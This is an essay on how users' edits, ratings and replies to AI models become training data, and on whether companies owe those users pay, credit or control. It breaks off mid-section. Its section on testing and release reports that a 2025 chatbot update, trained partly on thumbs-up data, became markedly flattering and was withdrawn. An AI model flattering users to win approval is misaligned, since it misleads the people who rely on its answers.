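# User corrections as AI training data, and what is owed to the people who make them

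## How a user's correction reaches a model's training

People often correct AI assistants by rewriting a sentence the assistant drafted, telling it that an answer was wrong, asking for another attempt or pressing a thumbs-down button. The companies that run these assistants record much of this, and several train later models on the records. A *correction signal* is anything a user does in ordinary use that shows whether an output was good. Users are not normally paid or credited for these signals, and people disagree about whether the companies owe users anything.

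Suppose a pharmacist asks an assistant to draft a leaflet for a patient who is starting a new medicine. The draft says to take one tablet twice daily, but the right dose is one tablet once daily, so the pharmacist changes that word and prints the leaflet. Edits like this are common. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI-drafted notes with the versions that 73 clinicians filed, and 27.3% of the edited passages involved medication, often a dose or a frequency. Such errors can kill patients. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of typing "daily" instead of "weekly" in the directions for methotrexate capsules.

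### Capture

The pharmacist's edit can train a model only if the software records it. The software can save both the draft and her version if she works in the assistant's own editor. But if she pastes the draft into a word processor and fixes it there, the company has only the original draft, which looks successful because nobody complained about it.

The stored record of prompts, outputs and user actions is the *interaction log*. For an edit, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe an entry with three parts: the context (the request, plus material such as the document the user is working on), the model's response, and the text as the user left it. Commercial logs can hold a good deal more. For its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub lists file names and the code around the user's cursor alongside the outputs that users accept or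 modify. Other signals leave other records:

| Signal | What the user does | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Changes the text or code that the model produced | The request, the draft and the changed version |
| Corrective message | Replies that the answer was wrong, and perhaps how | The conversation so far, the answer and the reply |
| Regeneration | Asks for a new answer to the same prompt | The prompt and both answers, but no reason |
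| Rating | Presses thumbs up or down, or adds an emoji | The mark, usually with the conversation around it |
| Acceptance or rejection | Keeps, dismisses or ignores what the model offered | The output and what became of it |

Only the edit and some of the corrective messages contain the right answer. If the pharmacist had typed "that's wrong", the log would show only that the leaflet had a fault somewhere, and a thumbs-down would show even less. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) sort critical replies into four kinds, in which the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, or asks for clarification. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement that a developer infers from behaviour like this, without asking for a rating.

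Acceptance is the hardest signal to interpret. In the hospital pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. Presumably some of these notes were fine and others went unedited because the physician was in a hurry, but both cases look the same in the log.

Users reply to chatbots much more often than they rate them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages were new attempts at an earlier request that included some feedback, 4.8% repeated a request with nothing added, and 1.25% were praise. The 26.5% overstates the number of corrections because it includes messages that only supplied a detail the user had left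 out. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta found that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart-shaped "Love" reaction.

### Permission, personal details and filtering

Whether the leaflet can be used for training depends first on the pharmacist's type of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a common arrangement, in which the company may train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on those from business accounts by default. So a pharmacist with a personal account may contribute every leaflet, even if colleagues on the hospital's business account contribute nothing by default. Even after a user has opted out, rating a response with a thumbs up or down may send the entire conversation into training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for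 model training?* gives a storage period of up to five years for a conversation that a user has rated.

Next, the company tries to remove personal details. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). This protects the patient whose name is on the leaflet. However, the people who build the training set may not know which pharmacist made the correction, which matters to anyone who wants to pay or credit her.

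The next step is filtering, because many corrections would do harm if a model applied them to everybody. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but it shouldn't lead a model to make everyone's pasta recipes vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and 47.9% of the feedback was classified as applying. A human reviewer checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%.

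The pharmacist's edit shows why this is difficult. She may have changed the frequency to once daily because the medicine is always taken once a day, in which case every future leaflet should say so. Or she may have reduced it because this patient's kidneys work poorly, and a model that learned to make the same change would tell other patients to take too little. The two edits are identical in the log unless the request mentioned the kidneys.

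### Conversion into training material

An edit that survives filtering can be used in three ways, and Misra and colleagues point out that one edit can serve all three. The corrected leaflet can be an example to imitate. The draft and the corrected leaflet can form a pair in which the corrected version is the better one. The amount of editing can serve as a penalty, so that training pushes the model towards drafts that users leave alone.

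A corrective message needs an extra step because a person or a model has to write the better answer. Jin and colleagues have a model rewrite its answer based on the user's reply, and they discard the rewrite if an automatic scorer rates it below the original. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses one prompt to extract the relevant suggestions from the user's replies and another to revise the first answer to follow them. Google also uses human reviewers, who read a subset of chats, judge the responses and "suggest better responses". In each case the user supplies the objection, but a model or a hired reviewer writes the answer used for training.

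### The training methods

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the blank almost at random. Many small adjustments to the weights then make "right" or "around" more likely. User corrections change the same weights, through one or more of three methods.

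In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Training on the pharmacist's request and the corrected leaflet adjusts the model's weights to make that leaflet a more likely response. The method treats the whole text as right, including any clumsy sentence the pharmacist had no time to fix. GitHub used it to build a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, training on editing sessions that staff volunteers had let the company record. The model beat the general-purpose models GitHub had tried. However, GitHub's engineers found that this kind of fine-tuning shows a model good suggestions but cannot explicitly teach it what makes a suggestion bad.

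*Preference learning* uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The edited text only has to improve on the draft, so the method suits users who fix only the worst problem. The two leaflet texts differ by one word, so the pair isolates the correction unusually well.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers. A scoring system gives each answer a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can be based on *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "twice" to "once" takes three letter changes. Rewording the leaflet's greeting would take more, so a reward based on edit distance alone would penalize the wrong dose less than the greeting. Rewards can also be based on ratings.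 Han and colleagues assembled a million examples of chatbot replies, some with a Love reaction and most without, and trained a separate model to predict the chance that a reply would get one. They used that prediction as one reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements.

### Testing and release

A retrained model is tested before it is released to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks at that time: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. These checks can miss problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update whose training included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down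 data, and began withdrawing it three days later after finding that the model had become markedly flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that the rating data had probably contributed.

Many candidate models are never released. GitHub tested nearly thirty versions of its edit-prediction model over one summer, and none was good enough to replace the one in use. A correction can therefore go through every stage of training and end up in a model that no customer uses. At the coding tool Cursor, by contrast, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they go from user reactions to a released update in about five hours.

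### Changing the model and remembering the user

When an assistant stops repeating a mistake, it has often only saved a note, though the user may think the model has learned. Many assistants can store a preference with the user's account, for instance that a pharmacist wants leaflets in large type and short sentences, and include it in the model's input in later conversations. This does not change the model's weights or the leaflets it writes for other users. OpenAI treats chat history, memory and training as separate uses of a conversation, and offers a temporary chat that is excluded from all three.

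A developer can also take a middle course, Misra and colleagues note, and fine-tune on the edits of one person or group, changing the weights only for them. The route a correction takes affects what the corrector gets back. A stored preference benefits the pharmacist the next morning. If her dose correction goes into the general model, it may help thousands of strangers, but it helps her only if she is still using the product when the new version arrives and asks about that medicine again.

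### Users and paid annotators

Companies also buy judgements of this sort. A *paid annotator* is a person whom a company hires to write, compare or rate model outputs for training. The company picks the annotator's tasks and writes the guidelines, whereas the pharmacist's task came from a patient who brought in a prescription.

Annotators compare two answers because it is their job, whereas users edit because they need the result, as Misra and colleagues stress. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* connects heavier editing with billing rules and legal scrutiny as well as with plain errors. Misra and colleagues take the user's stake as a reason to expect edits of reasonable quality, and note that annotators' work typically needs a separate quality check. Their expectation seems right for the leaflet the pharmacist is editing. But she has no stake in the next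 thousand leaflets, no supervisor at the AI company asks her whether the change holds in general, and any checking is done later by filters.

Annotators' pay varies widely. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, reports that some contractors in Kenya earned as little as $1.50 an hour removing content from Meta's platforms, and that this content was later used in attempts to automate the job. He also reports that the industry's biggest spending has moved towards data from experts with doctorates. The pharmacy pays the pharmacist a salary for dispensing medicines, but the AI company pays her nothing for the edit, and she or her employer may be paying for the assistant.

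Sometimes one organisation has both data from everyday work and data annotated for training. Pais and colleagues, working with Amazon Pharmacy, had 1.5 million medication directions that technicians had typed and pharmacists had verified, and another 1,000 that experts had annotated. They trained one model on the 1.5 million and built a second system on the 1,000, adding pharmacy rules and safety stops that could prevent it from answering. Overall, the first model made 1.51 times as many errors of the kind that a pharmacist has to catch. But on the cases where the safety stops let the second system answer, the first model made fewer of these errors than the second. The rules and stops account for part of the overall gap, so the result does not show which kind of data is worth more.

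### Four views, and the facts behind them

Some people think users are already repaid with a useful assistant, often free or cheap, and better ones later. Others think correcting a model is work, so the companies should pay for it. A third group thinks the people whose knowledge improves a model should get credit, whether or not they are paid. A fourth group cares most about control, and thinks users should decide whether anyone trains on their corrections and for what purpose.

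Part of this disagreement is about fairness, which no experiment will resolve, but the rest depends on facts. The case for crediting expertise is weak if corrections mostly express personal taste or restate requests, and much stronger if many of them fix dose errors that only a pharmacist would spot. How models learn from corrections matters for control, because a user who changes her mind will want to know whether a company can remove her correction from the weights. The size of the gain matters both to people who say better models are repayment enough and to people who want a share of the proceeds. Crediting or paying individuals also requires a way to trace part of the gain to one person, and paying them requires putting a price on that part.

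## The view that users are already repaid

When the pharmacist changed "twice" to "once", she got a correct leaflet. People who think the company owes her nothing more usually argue first that she made the edit for herself. They add that she can use the assistant now and will have a better one later, that she lost nothing when the company stored her edit, that one edit barely changes a model, and that she could have read the terms. These arguments are largely independent, and some are much better than others.

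The companies mostly say that users benefit from a better model. When GitHub announced in 2026 that it would train on Copilot users' interactions unless they opted out, it wrote that this would "improve model performance for all users" and fitted "established industry practices". It had some evidence of improvement, because users had accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after GitHub began training on data from Microsoft employees. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also promises "better models for all users", along with safer ones. Neither announcement describes the better models as payment, though GitHub's thanks the users who take part.

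### Correcting for one's own purposes

Misra and colleagues describe user edits as "freely generated deployment data" for "never-ending fine-tuning", and call the usual reliance on annotators "inherently expensive". They are discussing the cost of data and make no claim about what anyone deserves. But the contrast suggests an argument that annotators would not do the work without pay, whereas a pharmacist using the model would correct a wrong dose even if the company deleted its logs that night.

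So the company doesn't need to pay the pharmacist to get her edit, but that doesn't settle whether paying her nothing would be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who would accept as little as $50 for an old television and a buyer who would pay as much as $100. They settle on $75, and each comes out $25 ahead. The seller would have taken $50, but nobody thinks this entitles the buyer to the television at that price. The pharmacist would accept roughly nothing for an edit she is making anyway, so the possible prices range from roughly nothing to whatever the edit is worth to the company.

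Bargaining theory can be used to pick a price within the range. The mathematician John Nash proposed the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose the edit is worth 10 cents to the company and the pharmacist loses nothing by making it. At a price of *p* cents, she gains *p* and the company gains 10 − *p*. The product, *p*(10 − *p*), is highest at 5 cents, where it is 25, and is zero when the price is zero. However, Nash's solution takes each side's bargaining position as given, and the company's position is strong. If this pharmacist refuses, another pharmacist's edit will probably do just as well, so hers may be worth far less than 10 cents to the company. The argument that she would have made the edit anyway therefore supports paying her little or nothing only when combined with the argument that one edit adds almost nothing.

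Defenders can also reply that people constantly benefit from what others do for their own reasons, and don't normally owe them for it. A restaurant that drops a dish because diners keep leaving it on the plate owes the diners nothing. This seems right, and a regeneration or a thumbs-down is much like the uneaten dish. The comparison fits the pharmacist's edit less well, because the edit also supplies the correction.

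### The reCAPTCHA case

An American court has considered a similar complaint. In 2014 Gabriela Rojas-Lozano signed up for Gmail and had to type two distorted words to prove she was human. According to her complaint, Google already knew the first word, the second came from a scanned text that its software had failed to read, and typing the second did nothing for security. Google showed each unreadable word to several people until their answers agreed, then used the result in Google Books, Google Maps or paid transcription for customers such as the *New York Times*. She sued, arguing that Google was getting free labour without telling anyone.

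In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, Corley (2016), a federal magistrate judge in California, dismissed Rojas-Lozano's case and refused to let her amend her complaint. At that stage a judge has to treat the alleged facts as true, so Google's profit was not in dispute, but Rojas-Lozano had shown no loss. "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage," Corley wrote. Rojas-Lozano had not claimed that she would have refused to type the second word if she had known its purpose, and her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. Corley found no California policy that entitles a person to payment for typing one word in return for a free service. The wage laws didn't help Rojas-Lozano because she was not Google's employee. In weighing harm against benefit, Corley counted the free Gmail account and the improvement to Maps and Books, much as AI companies now point to better models.

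Corley also held that reCAPTCHA was neither a good nor a service under the consumer statute at issue. The law professor Eric Goldman found this puzzling. He wrote in *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016) that the holding seemed to exempt some dealings between companies and customers from the normal rules for marketplace exchanges, and he expected defendants to cite it.

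In one respect the ruling helps AI companies more than it helped Google, because the pharmacist's edit was useful to her, while typing the second word was extra work done only for Google. But Corley repeatedly cited the "few seconds" that typing a word takes, and a physician who corrects AI-drafted notes every day spends much longer and draws on years of training. The result also depended on what the statutes covered. Corley contrasted the case with *Fraley v. Facebook*, in which users' complaint that Facebook had put their names and photographs into advertisements survived a motion to dismiss. She noted that a California statute recognises the commercial value of a person's identity. She knew of no statute that put a value on transcribing a word, though a legislature could pass one for transcriptions or corrections.

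### The service as payment

The most common defence is that users get a valuable service in return. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that people pay for search engines and social networks with their data. She added, in a passage quoted by Natvik and Tangerås (2024), that this need not be a problem if users are happy that the data is "a fair price to pay for the services they get in return". Natvik and Tangerås's economic model of a platform that earns money from personalised advertising supports part of this defence. If data about users is valuable enough, the platform makes the most profit by charging them nothing. Users who give only data in exchange for the service then supply an efficient amount of it, but the gains can still be split very unevenly.

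Some defenders deny that data is payment at all, as ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, does in *Big Tech’s Free Online Services Aren’t Costing Consumers Their Privacy* (2023). A draft of the EU's telecoms code, quoted in *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), instead counted personal data that users provide for a "free" service as a form of remuneration. If data is payment, it makes sense to ask whether users pay too much, but if it isn't, defenders can't say that the company paid for the pharmacist's edit by providing the assistant.

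Suppose that each month a free assistant is worth $30 to the pharmacist, running it for her costs the company $5, and her logs are worth $6 to the company. She gains $30 and the company gains $1, so it would be strange to complain that the company had taken too much.

Someone can get a large share of the gains and still be treated unfairly, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gains from the sale, yet most people still think the seller took advantage of her. But the seller was using her desperation, and few people need a chatbot as badly as she needed water.

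Now suppose the company charges $20 a month. The pharmacist gains $10 and the company gains $21, including the $6 from her logs. If she switches training off, the company's gain falls to $15, but she still pays $20 and gains $10, so she was getting nothing for the logs.

GitHub's policy covers its paying Pro and Pro+ subscribers, and Anthropic's covers its Pro and Max subscribers. Both companies let users opt out, and GitHub tells those who opt out that they can still "take full advantage of the AI features". This is good for users who want control, but it undermines the idea that the service is payment for corrections, because people who supply none get the same service. The better model that comes later has the same problem, because it is for "all users", whether or not they contributed.

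Defenders might reply that subscriptions would cost more if companies couldn't train on the logs. That may be true, but neither announcement mentions a lower price. Defenders might also say that subscribers who leave training on are volunteers, and that volunteers are owed thanks, but that describes only the users who made a choice.

Surveys don't settle whether people see the exchange as fair. ITIF cites a 2019 survey by its own Center for Data Innovation, in which only one in four Americans wanted online services to collect less data if it meant paying a monthly fee. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found people unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. That 2025 survey asked about much more than corrections, and ITIF's may not apply to chatbots because it was about services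 such as Google and Facebook.

### Fair shares when both sides gain

Many philosophers think a deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who produces $10 of value an hour, could barely survive on $2, and has no other employer. At a wage of $3, the worker gains $1 an hour and the employer gains $7. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, applies this reasoning to technology companies. He argues that if a platform could offer the same benefits on better terms but refuses, it is exploiting the people who accept because they have no decent alternative.

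Defenders have a good reply, which philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*. They argue that offering the pharmacist an assistant can't be worse than offering her nothing, because nobody had a duty to build it, she would rather have it on these terms than not have it, and the arrangement harms no one else. According to the Encyclopedia, most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. Even if it is true, it only compares the assistant with no assistant, while the people who want a share of the gain are comparing two ways of running the same assistant.

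The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a test that suits defenders better. On his account, a fair price is the one a competitive market would produce if neither side were ignorant or under undue pressure. For most corrections that price might be close to zero, because so many people make them while getting something done and would lose nothing by supplying them. It would be higher for any kind of correction that companies need more of than ordinary use provides. Companies now spend large sums on expert annotators, which suggests that ordinary use doesn't provide enough of some specialist knowledge. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, points out that defences of low wages often rely on Wertheimer's idea as well as on the non-worseness claim, so rebutting one does not rebut the other, and the same is true of defences of unpaid corrections.

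### Taking nothing from the user

ITIF denies that data is like money mainly because data is *nonrivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A customer who pays $5 has $5 less, but someone who tells a platform that they like soccer still has that information. Likewise, the pharmacist still has her leaflet and still knows the dose.

The Facebook users in *Fraley* kept their names and faces too, and the court let their claim go ahead. ITIF was also writing about advertising, where the data describes the user, but a correction can contain a skill that the user sells. If a freelance medical writer checks leaflets inside an AI assistant, and her edits help to produce a model whose leaflets need no checking, she keeps her knowledge but loses her customers. It would be perverse to tell her that the better model is her reward, since that model put her out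 of work.

Defenders can answer that competition alone wrongs nobody. Teachers train people who may later compete with them, and patients gain if accurate leaflets become cheap. The writer's own edits also made little difference, because other people's edits would have improved the model without hers. These are good reasons not to compensate her for lost trade, but weaker reasons not to pay her for the edits, because teachers are usually paid to teach.

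### One correction adds almost nothing

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that much of what people call their data is "the creation of Facebook's own structure and processing". The same details written on paper would be worth relatively little. FEE, a free-market group, similarly rejects the comparison of technology companies to thieves waiting under somebody else's apple tree. The argument fits corrections well, because the pharmacist's edit is useful for training only to someone who has a model, the computers to train it and many other edits.

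All this supports giving the company a large share, but it's less clear that it supports giving the company everything. Suppose a million corrections together add $1 million to a model's value, but overlap so much that removing any one would lower that value by only a tenth of a cent. If each corrector received the value of her *marginal* contribution, the payments would total $1,000 and the company would keep the other $999,000. Paying each corrector the *average* contribution, $1, would use up the whole gain and reward a dose correction no better than a request for shorter sentences. According to the Encyclopedia, economists face the same difficulty with wages, because identical workers can add different amounts depending on how many are already employed.

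A company pays its electricity bill, even though a single kilowatt-hour makes no difference to the model, because the supplier can cut off the power. Individual users have no such leverage, but all of them together might. GitHub tells users that their contributions "make a meaningful difference". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an individual user contributes nothing worth paying for, unless GitHub means users as a group.

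The economist John Roemer's test says, roughly, that a group is exploited if everyone else dominates it and if, were its members to withdraw with their fair share of assets, they would do better and everyone else would do worse. If all Copilot users opted out of training, GitHub would lose something it evidently values. But the users would keep today's assistant and miss some later improvements, so they would not obviously do better. They would gain only if they could sell their corrections elsewhere or train their own model, which takes money and computers. So the test gives stronger support to the claim that GitHub depends on its users than to the claim that it exploits them.

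Defenders of this view can accept that users have a joint claim and say that the better model settles it, since users contributed and benefit as a group. This seems the strongest form of repayment by improvement, and it avoids the cost of sending small payments to millions of people. How well it works depends on who gets the improvement. If a company charges more for the better model, the people who corrected the old one have to pay for the improvement that was meant to repay them.

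### The terms were available

Rojas-Lozano's case also shows how broadly a court may apply a company's terms. Google's terms took effect when a user clicked to accept them, and she typed the two words before clicking. A Massachusetts court applied the terms anyway and sent her case to California. In *Gmail Terms of Service Apply to reCAPTCHA During Account Formation*, Goldman calls this generous to Google and attributes it to the terms' broad definition of "Services".

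ITIF says that people who dislike a platform's privacy policy are free to use another, and takes the search engine DuckDuckGo's 0.8% market share as a sign that few users care. Switching may not help much with chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six of the leading developers it examined trained on users' chats. Google's and Meta's policies gave no clear way to opt out. Susser adds that someone whose job requires a particular product can hardly refuse its terms.

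Even where refusing is easy, agreement to the terms mainly shows that the company had permission. Someone who sells a television for $50 has agreed to the price, but it may still be a bad price. Some users do more than agree. A pharmacist who reads the data-sharing setting and leaves it on because she wants strangers to get the right dose has made a gift, and it would be odd for her to ask for payment later. A user who never noticed the setting has not made a gift.

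## The view that correcting a model is work and should be paid

The AI company paid the pharmacist nothing for changing "twice" to "once" at the pharmacy, though it would have paid her for the same change if it had hired her to check leaflets. Some people conclude that she worked for the company without wages. Others think that, whether or not this counts as work, she bargains with the company from much the same weak position as a worker and should have similar protection.

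### From Lanier to Kim and Vincent

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined people earning money from their social media posts and other contributions to online culture. Five years later he co-wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which argues on economic grounds that treating data as free gives people less incentive to produce it and distributes the gains unequally. The paper proposes treating data at least partly as labour, so that producing it would bring some of the claims and bargaining rights that work brings.

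In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl blame the low price of data partly on *monopsony*, a market in which a few buyers have most of the power. Suppose a written explanation of a mistake is worth 12 cents to an AI company, and for each extra cent it offers, users write another thousand explanations a day. Several companies competing for them would bid the price up to 12 cents and get 12,000 a day. A single buyer offering *p* cents makes a daily profit of 1,000 × *p*(12 − *p*) cents, which is highest when *p* is 6. It therefore pays half as much per explanation and gets half as many, even though users would have written the others for less than they were worth to the company.

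This is an argument for paying people to do something extra. It doesn't apply to the pharmacist's edit, which she would make anyway, so if the company owes her money for it, the reason has to be fairness.

The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, one of Lanier's co-authors, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Radical Markets* (2018). They compared data production with "women's work", which societies long took for granted. Looking after children is work even though most parents do it for their own reasons and without pay, so producing data can be work under the same conditions. But the comparison doesn't show that the work should be paid in money, or who should pay.

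Kim and Vincent, in *Are We Horses?* (2026), ask whether users are more like workers or like horses that leave manure behind. They suggest that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs, the task Rojas-Lozano complained about, can be "a thin form of labor". Their main question is whether the terms are fair, not who owns the data. Bourne's point that Facebook's own processing creates much of what people call their data is a good reply to someone who claims to own it, but a weaker reply to a complaint about terms, because factory workers can complain about their wages without owning what the factory makes.

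### The everyday idea of work

In *Is Data Labor?* (2025), the business ethicist Julian David Jonker separates the question of whether producing data counts as work in the everyday sense from the question of whether the law should treat it like work. He thinks the law could be right to treat it like work even if it isn't work in the everyday sense.

In one of Jonker's examples, an investment analyst called Joti is relaxing with a video game when her spouse calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can reply that she is only playing a game. Johan, a professional player, is practising the same manoeuvre when his spouse calls. His spouse can complain that he works at dinner time, but can't say that he isn't busy. Jonker concludes that calling an activity work gives it a certain priority over other activities. People also expect work to involve effort and to meet some need, which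 is why they think it deserves pay and recognition.

Most data production fits the everyday idea of work poorly. Jonker describes a professor who types keywords into a search engine while researching a paper. The professor is working for the university, but few people would say that the professor is also working for the search company. A single query takes little skill and adds almost nothing to the search engine. Jonker uses the everyday idea of work to explain why many people find data as labour implausible, but he doesn't claim that the idea is correct.

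A pharmacist's correction looks more like work than a search does, because she needed years of training to notice the wrong dose, a patient could have been harmed if she had missed it, and she can truthfully tell her spouse that she is busy. These facts show only that she is working for the pharmacy, and the professor was working too. The edit takes no more effort than the pharmacy needed, so it is hard to say that she put in any for the AI company.

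If she instead prints the leaflet and then goes back to explain why this medicine is taken once a day, the extra two minutes mainly help the company and its other users, because she already has what she needs. This comes closest to work for the company in the everyday sense, whereas clicking for a new answer takes no more effort than a search. If she writes the explanation out of goodwill, though, she may be a volunteer.

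Two parties can also benefit from the same work and both owe something for it. If a couple hires a violinist for their wedding and a record label sells a recording of the performance, most people would expect the label to pay her, even though she played nothing extra for it. People who want payment for ordinary edits can argue that the pharmacist is in the same position. But the label owes the violinist for using her performance, regardless of the effort it took. If the comparison holds, payment for an edit should depend on what the company gets from it, and the pharmacist's effort matters mainly when she does something extra.

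### Bargaining power

To decide whether the law should treat data like labour, Jonker looks at why labour law exists. Most people have to sell their labour to get a steady income. An employer can usually manage without one worker more easily than the worker can without the job. Because no contract can list every task in advance, employers also have a lot of discretion, which they can abuse. Labour law therefore lets workers bargain together and sets minimum conditions.

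Jonker finds the same pattern online. Nearly everyone who uses the internet hands over data, a platform is barely affected when one person stops, and platforms keep data for purposes that perhaps nobody has thought of yet. He concludes that the law should borrow from labour law, and he thinks data unions and data strikes are the most promising options. He expects less from clearer terms of service, because users who understand the terms still can't change them. More competition might improve the terms somewhat, but even a small company has little to fear from losing one user's data.

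Part of Jonker's argument fits AI assistants well. The company can easily do without one pharmacist, and a correction she makes today may later train a system that writes leaflets without a pharmacist. But Jonker compares people's need for an income with their routine exposure of data online, and these are quite different kinds of pressure. A worker who turns down a job may be unable to pay the rent, whereas a Copilot user who switches training off loses nothing. Minimum wages exist largely because people who need money will accept very bad offers. Jonker's argument therefore better supports a right to bargain collectively over corrections than a minimum price for them.

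### Which corrections give users leverage

The strength of users' position also depends on the kind of correction they make. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as activities that "produce digital records useful for capital generation". By this definition, the pharmacist performs data labour when she edits in the assistant, but not when she makes the same change in a word processor that records nothing for the company. The definition covers people who supply something useful, but it takes a further argument to show that anyone should pay them.

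Li and colleagues describe six dimensions on which data labour varies. They don't place corrections of AI output on them, but their examples suggest rough positions:

| Dimension | Edit | Rating | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility: do people know that the company captures it? | Often not | Usually | Often not |
| End-use awareness: do they know how it makes money? | Rarely | Partly | Rarely |
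| Collaboration: do they produce it together? | Seldom | No | No |
| Openness: can the public use the data? | No | No | No |
| Replaceability: could many other people supply it? | Depends on the expertise | Mostly yes | Yes |
| Livelihood overlap: is it part of their job? | Often | Seldom | Sometimes |

The people with the most bargaining power may be the least likely to realise it. Anyone who presses a thumbs-down button knows that they are sending the company a message, but millions of others can do the same. A specialist's edit may be hard to replace, but it feels like ordinary typing, and she may not know that the company keeps it. Li and colleagues therefore treat making this collection visible as the first step for people like her.

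They distinguish an individual's power to withhold data from a group's power over a company, which normally requires large numbers of people. Users who correct an assistant work alone and rarely know one another, which makes them hard to organise, though pharmacists at least share a profession. Closed logs also help a little, because if a company honours a request to delete a correction, no public copies remain for other companies to use, unlike with text scraped from the web.

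Li and colleagues also discuss the "shelf life" of data. Most correct doses will still be correct in five years, so if every pharmacist stopped tomorrow, the company could keep training on the corrections it already had. Programmers are in a stronger position because old fixes go out of date as software changes.

### Whether the company exploits its users

Even someone with no leverage can have a fair complaint. Susser defines wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way. He deliberately avoids Marx's account, which assumed that labour alone creates value, an assumption that he and many Marxists reject. For Susser, the process can be unfair, as when one side deceives the other, or the result can be unfair, when one side takes too much of the gain. Treatment is degrading when it uses a person's weakness as an opportunity.

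A company that hid its training setting would treat the pharmacist unfairly in the first way. It may or may not take too much of the gain, since a user with a good free assistant may well be getting most of it. Correcting a leaflet isn't obviously degrading. The freelance medical writer whose edits help build her replacement has a stronger complaint, particularly if her only large client insists on one assistant and she can't switch training off. Susser says such judgements have to be made case by case, by looking at how vulnerable people are and what alternatives they have.

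Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, use a different test for exploitation. One side exploits another when it intentionally uses a significant advantage in knowledge, power or resources to offer terms that the other accepts but would never accept on a more equal footing. They are writing about targeted advertising and recommendation systems, and they think individual users have only a weak complaint about these, because users and platforms create behavioural data together, so users don't already have it to bargain with, and because one person's data is nearly worthless. They compare it to a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle when many other people own identical pieces and a collector has to spend heavily to assemble the whole.

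The jigsaw comparison works for corrections that thousands of people make, but less well for a specialist who is one of the few people to have noticed a mistake. The point about joint creation is also weaker for edits than for clicks. Benn and Lazar allow that people may have a special claim to what they produced on their own, and although the model wrote the leaflet, the pharmacist alone supplied the word "once".

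Benn and Lazar think that users have a much stronger complaint as a group. Their combined data is essential, yet the companies get a disproportionate share of the money and, more importantly, of the knowledge and power that come with it. Users accept this because they can't coordinate. The argument about knowledge applies to corrections. A company with a large enough log of pharmacists' edits can see which medicines its assistant gets wrong and how often. Hospitals and drug regulators would like to know this too, and paying each pharmacist a few dollars would not give them that information.

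This test is hard to apply because nobody knows what users would demand if they could coordinate. They might ask for money, a cheaper subscription, or a published list of the model's errors, or they might ask for nothing as long as the assistant stays free.

### Wages and dividends

The simplest remedy is to pay for each correction. Existing American wage law is unlikely to require this, since Corley rejected Rojas-Lozano's wage argument because Rojas-Lozano was not Google's employee. Lanier and Weyl want new rules, and ask how a "minimum data wage" would work for activities that people enjoy.

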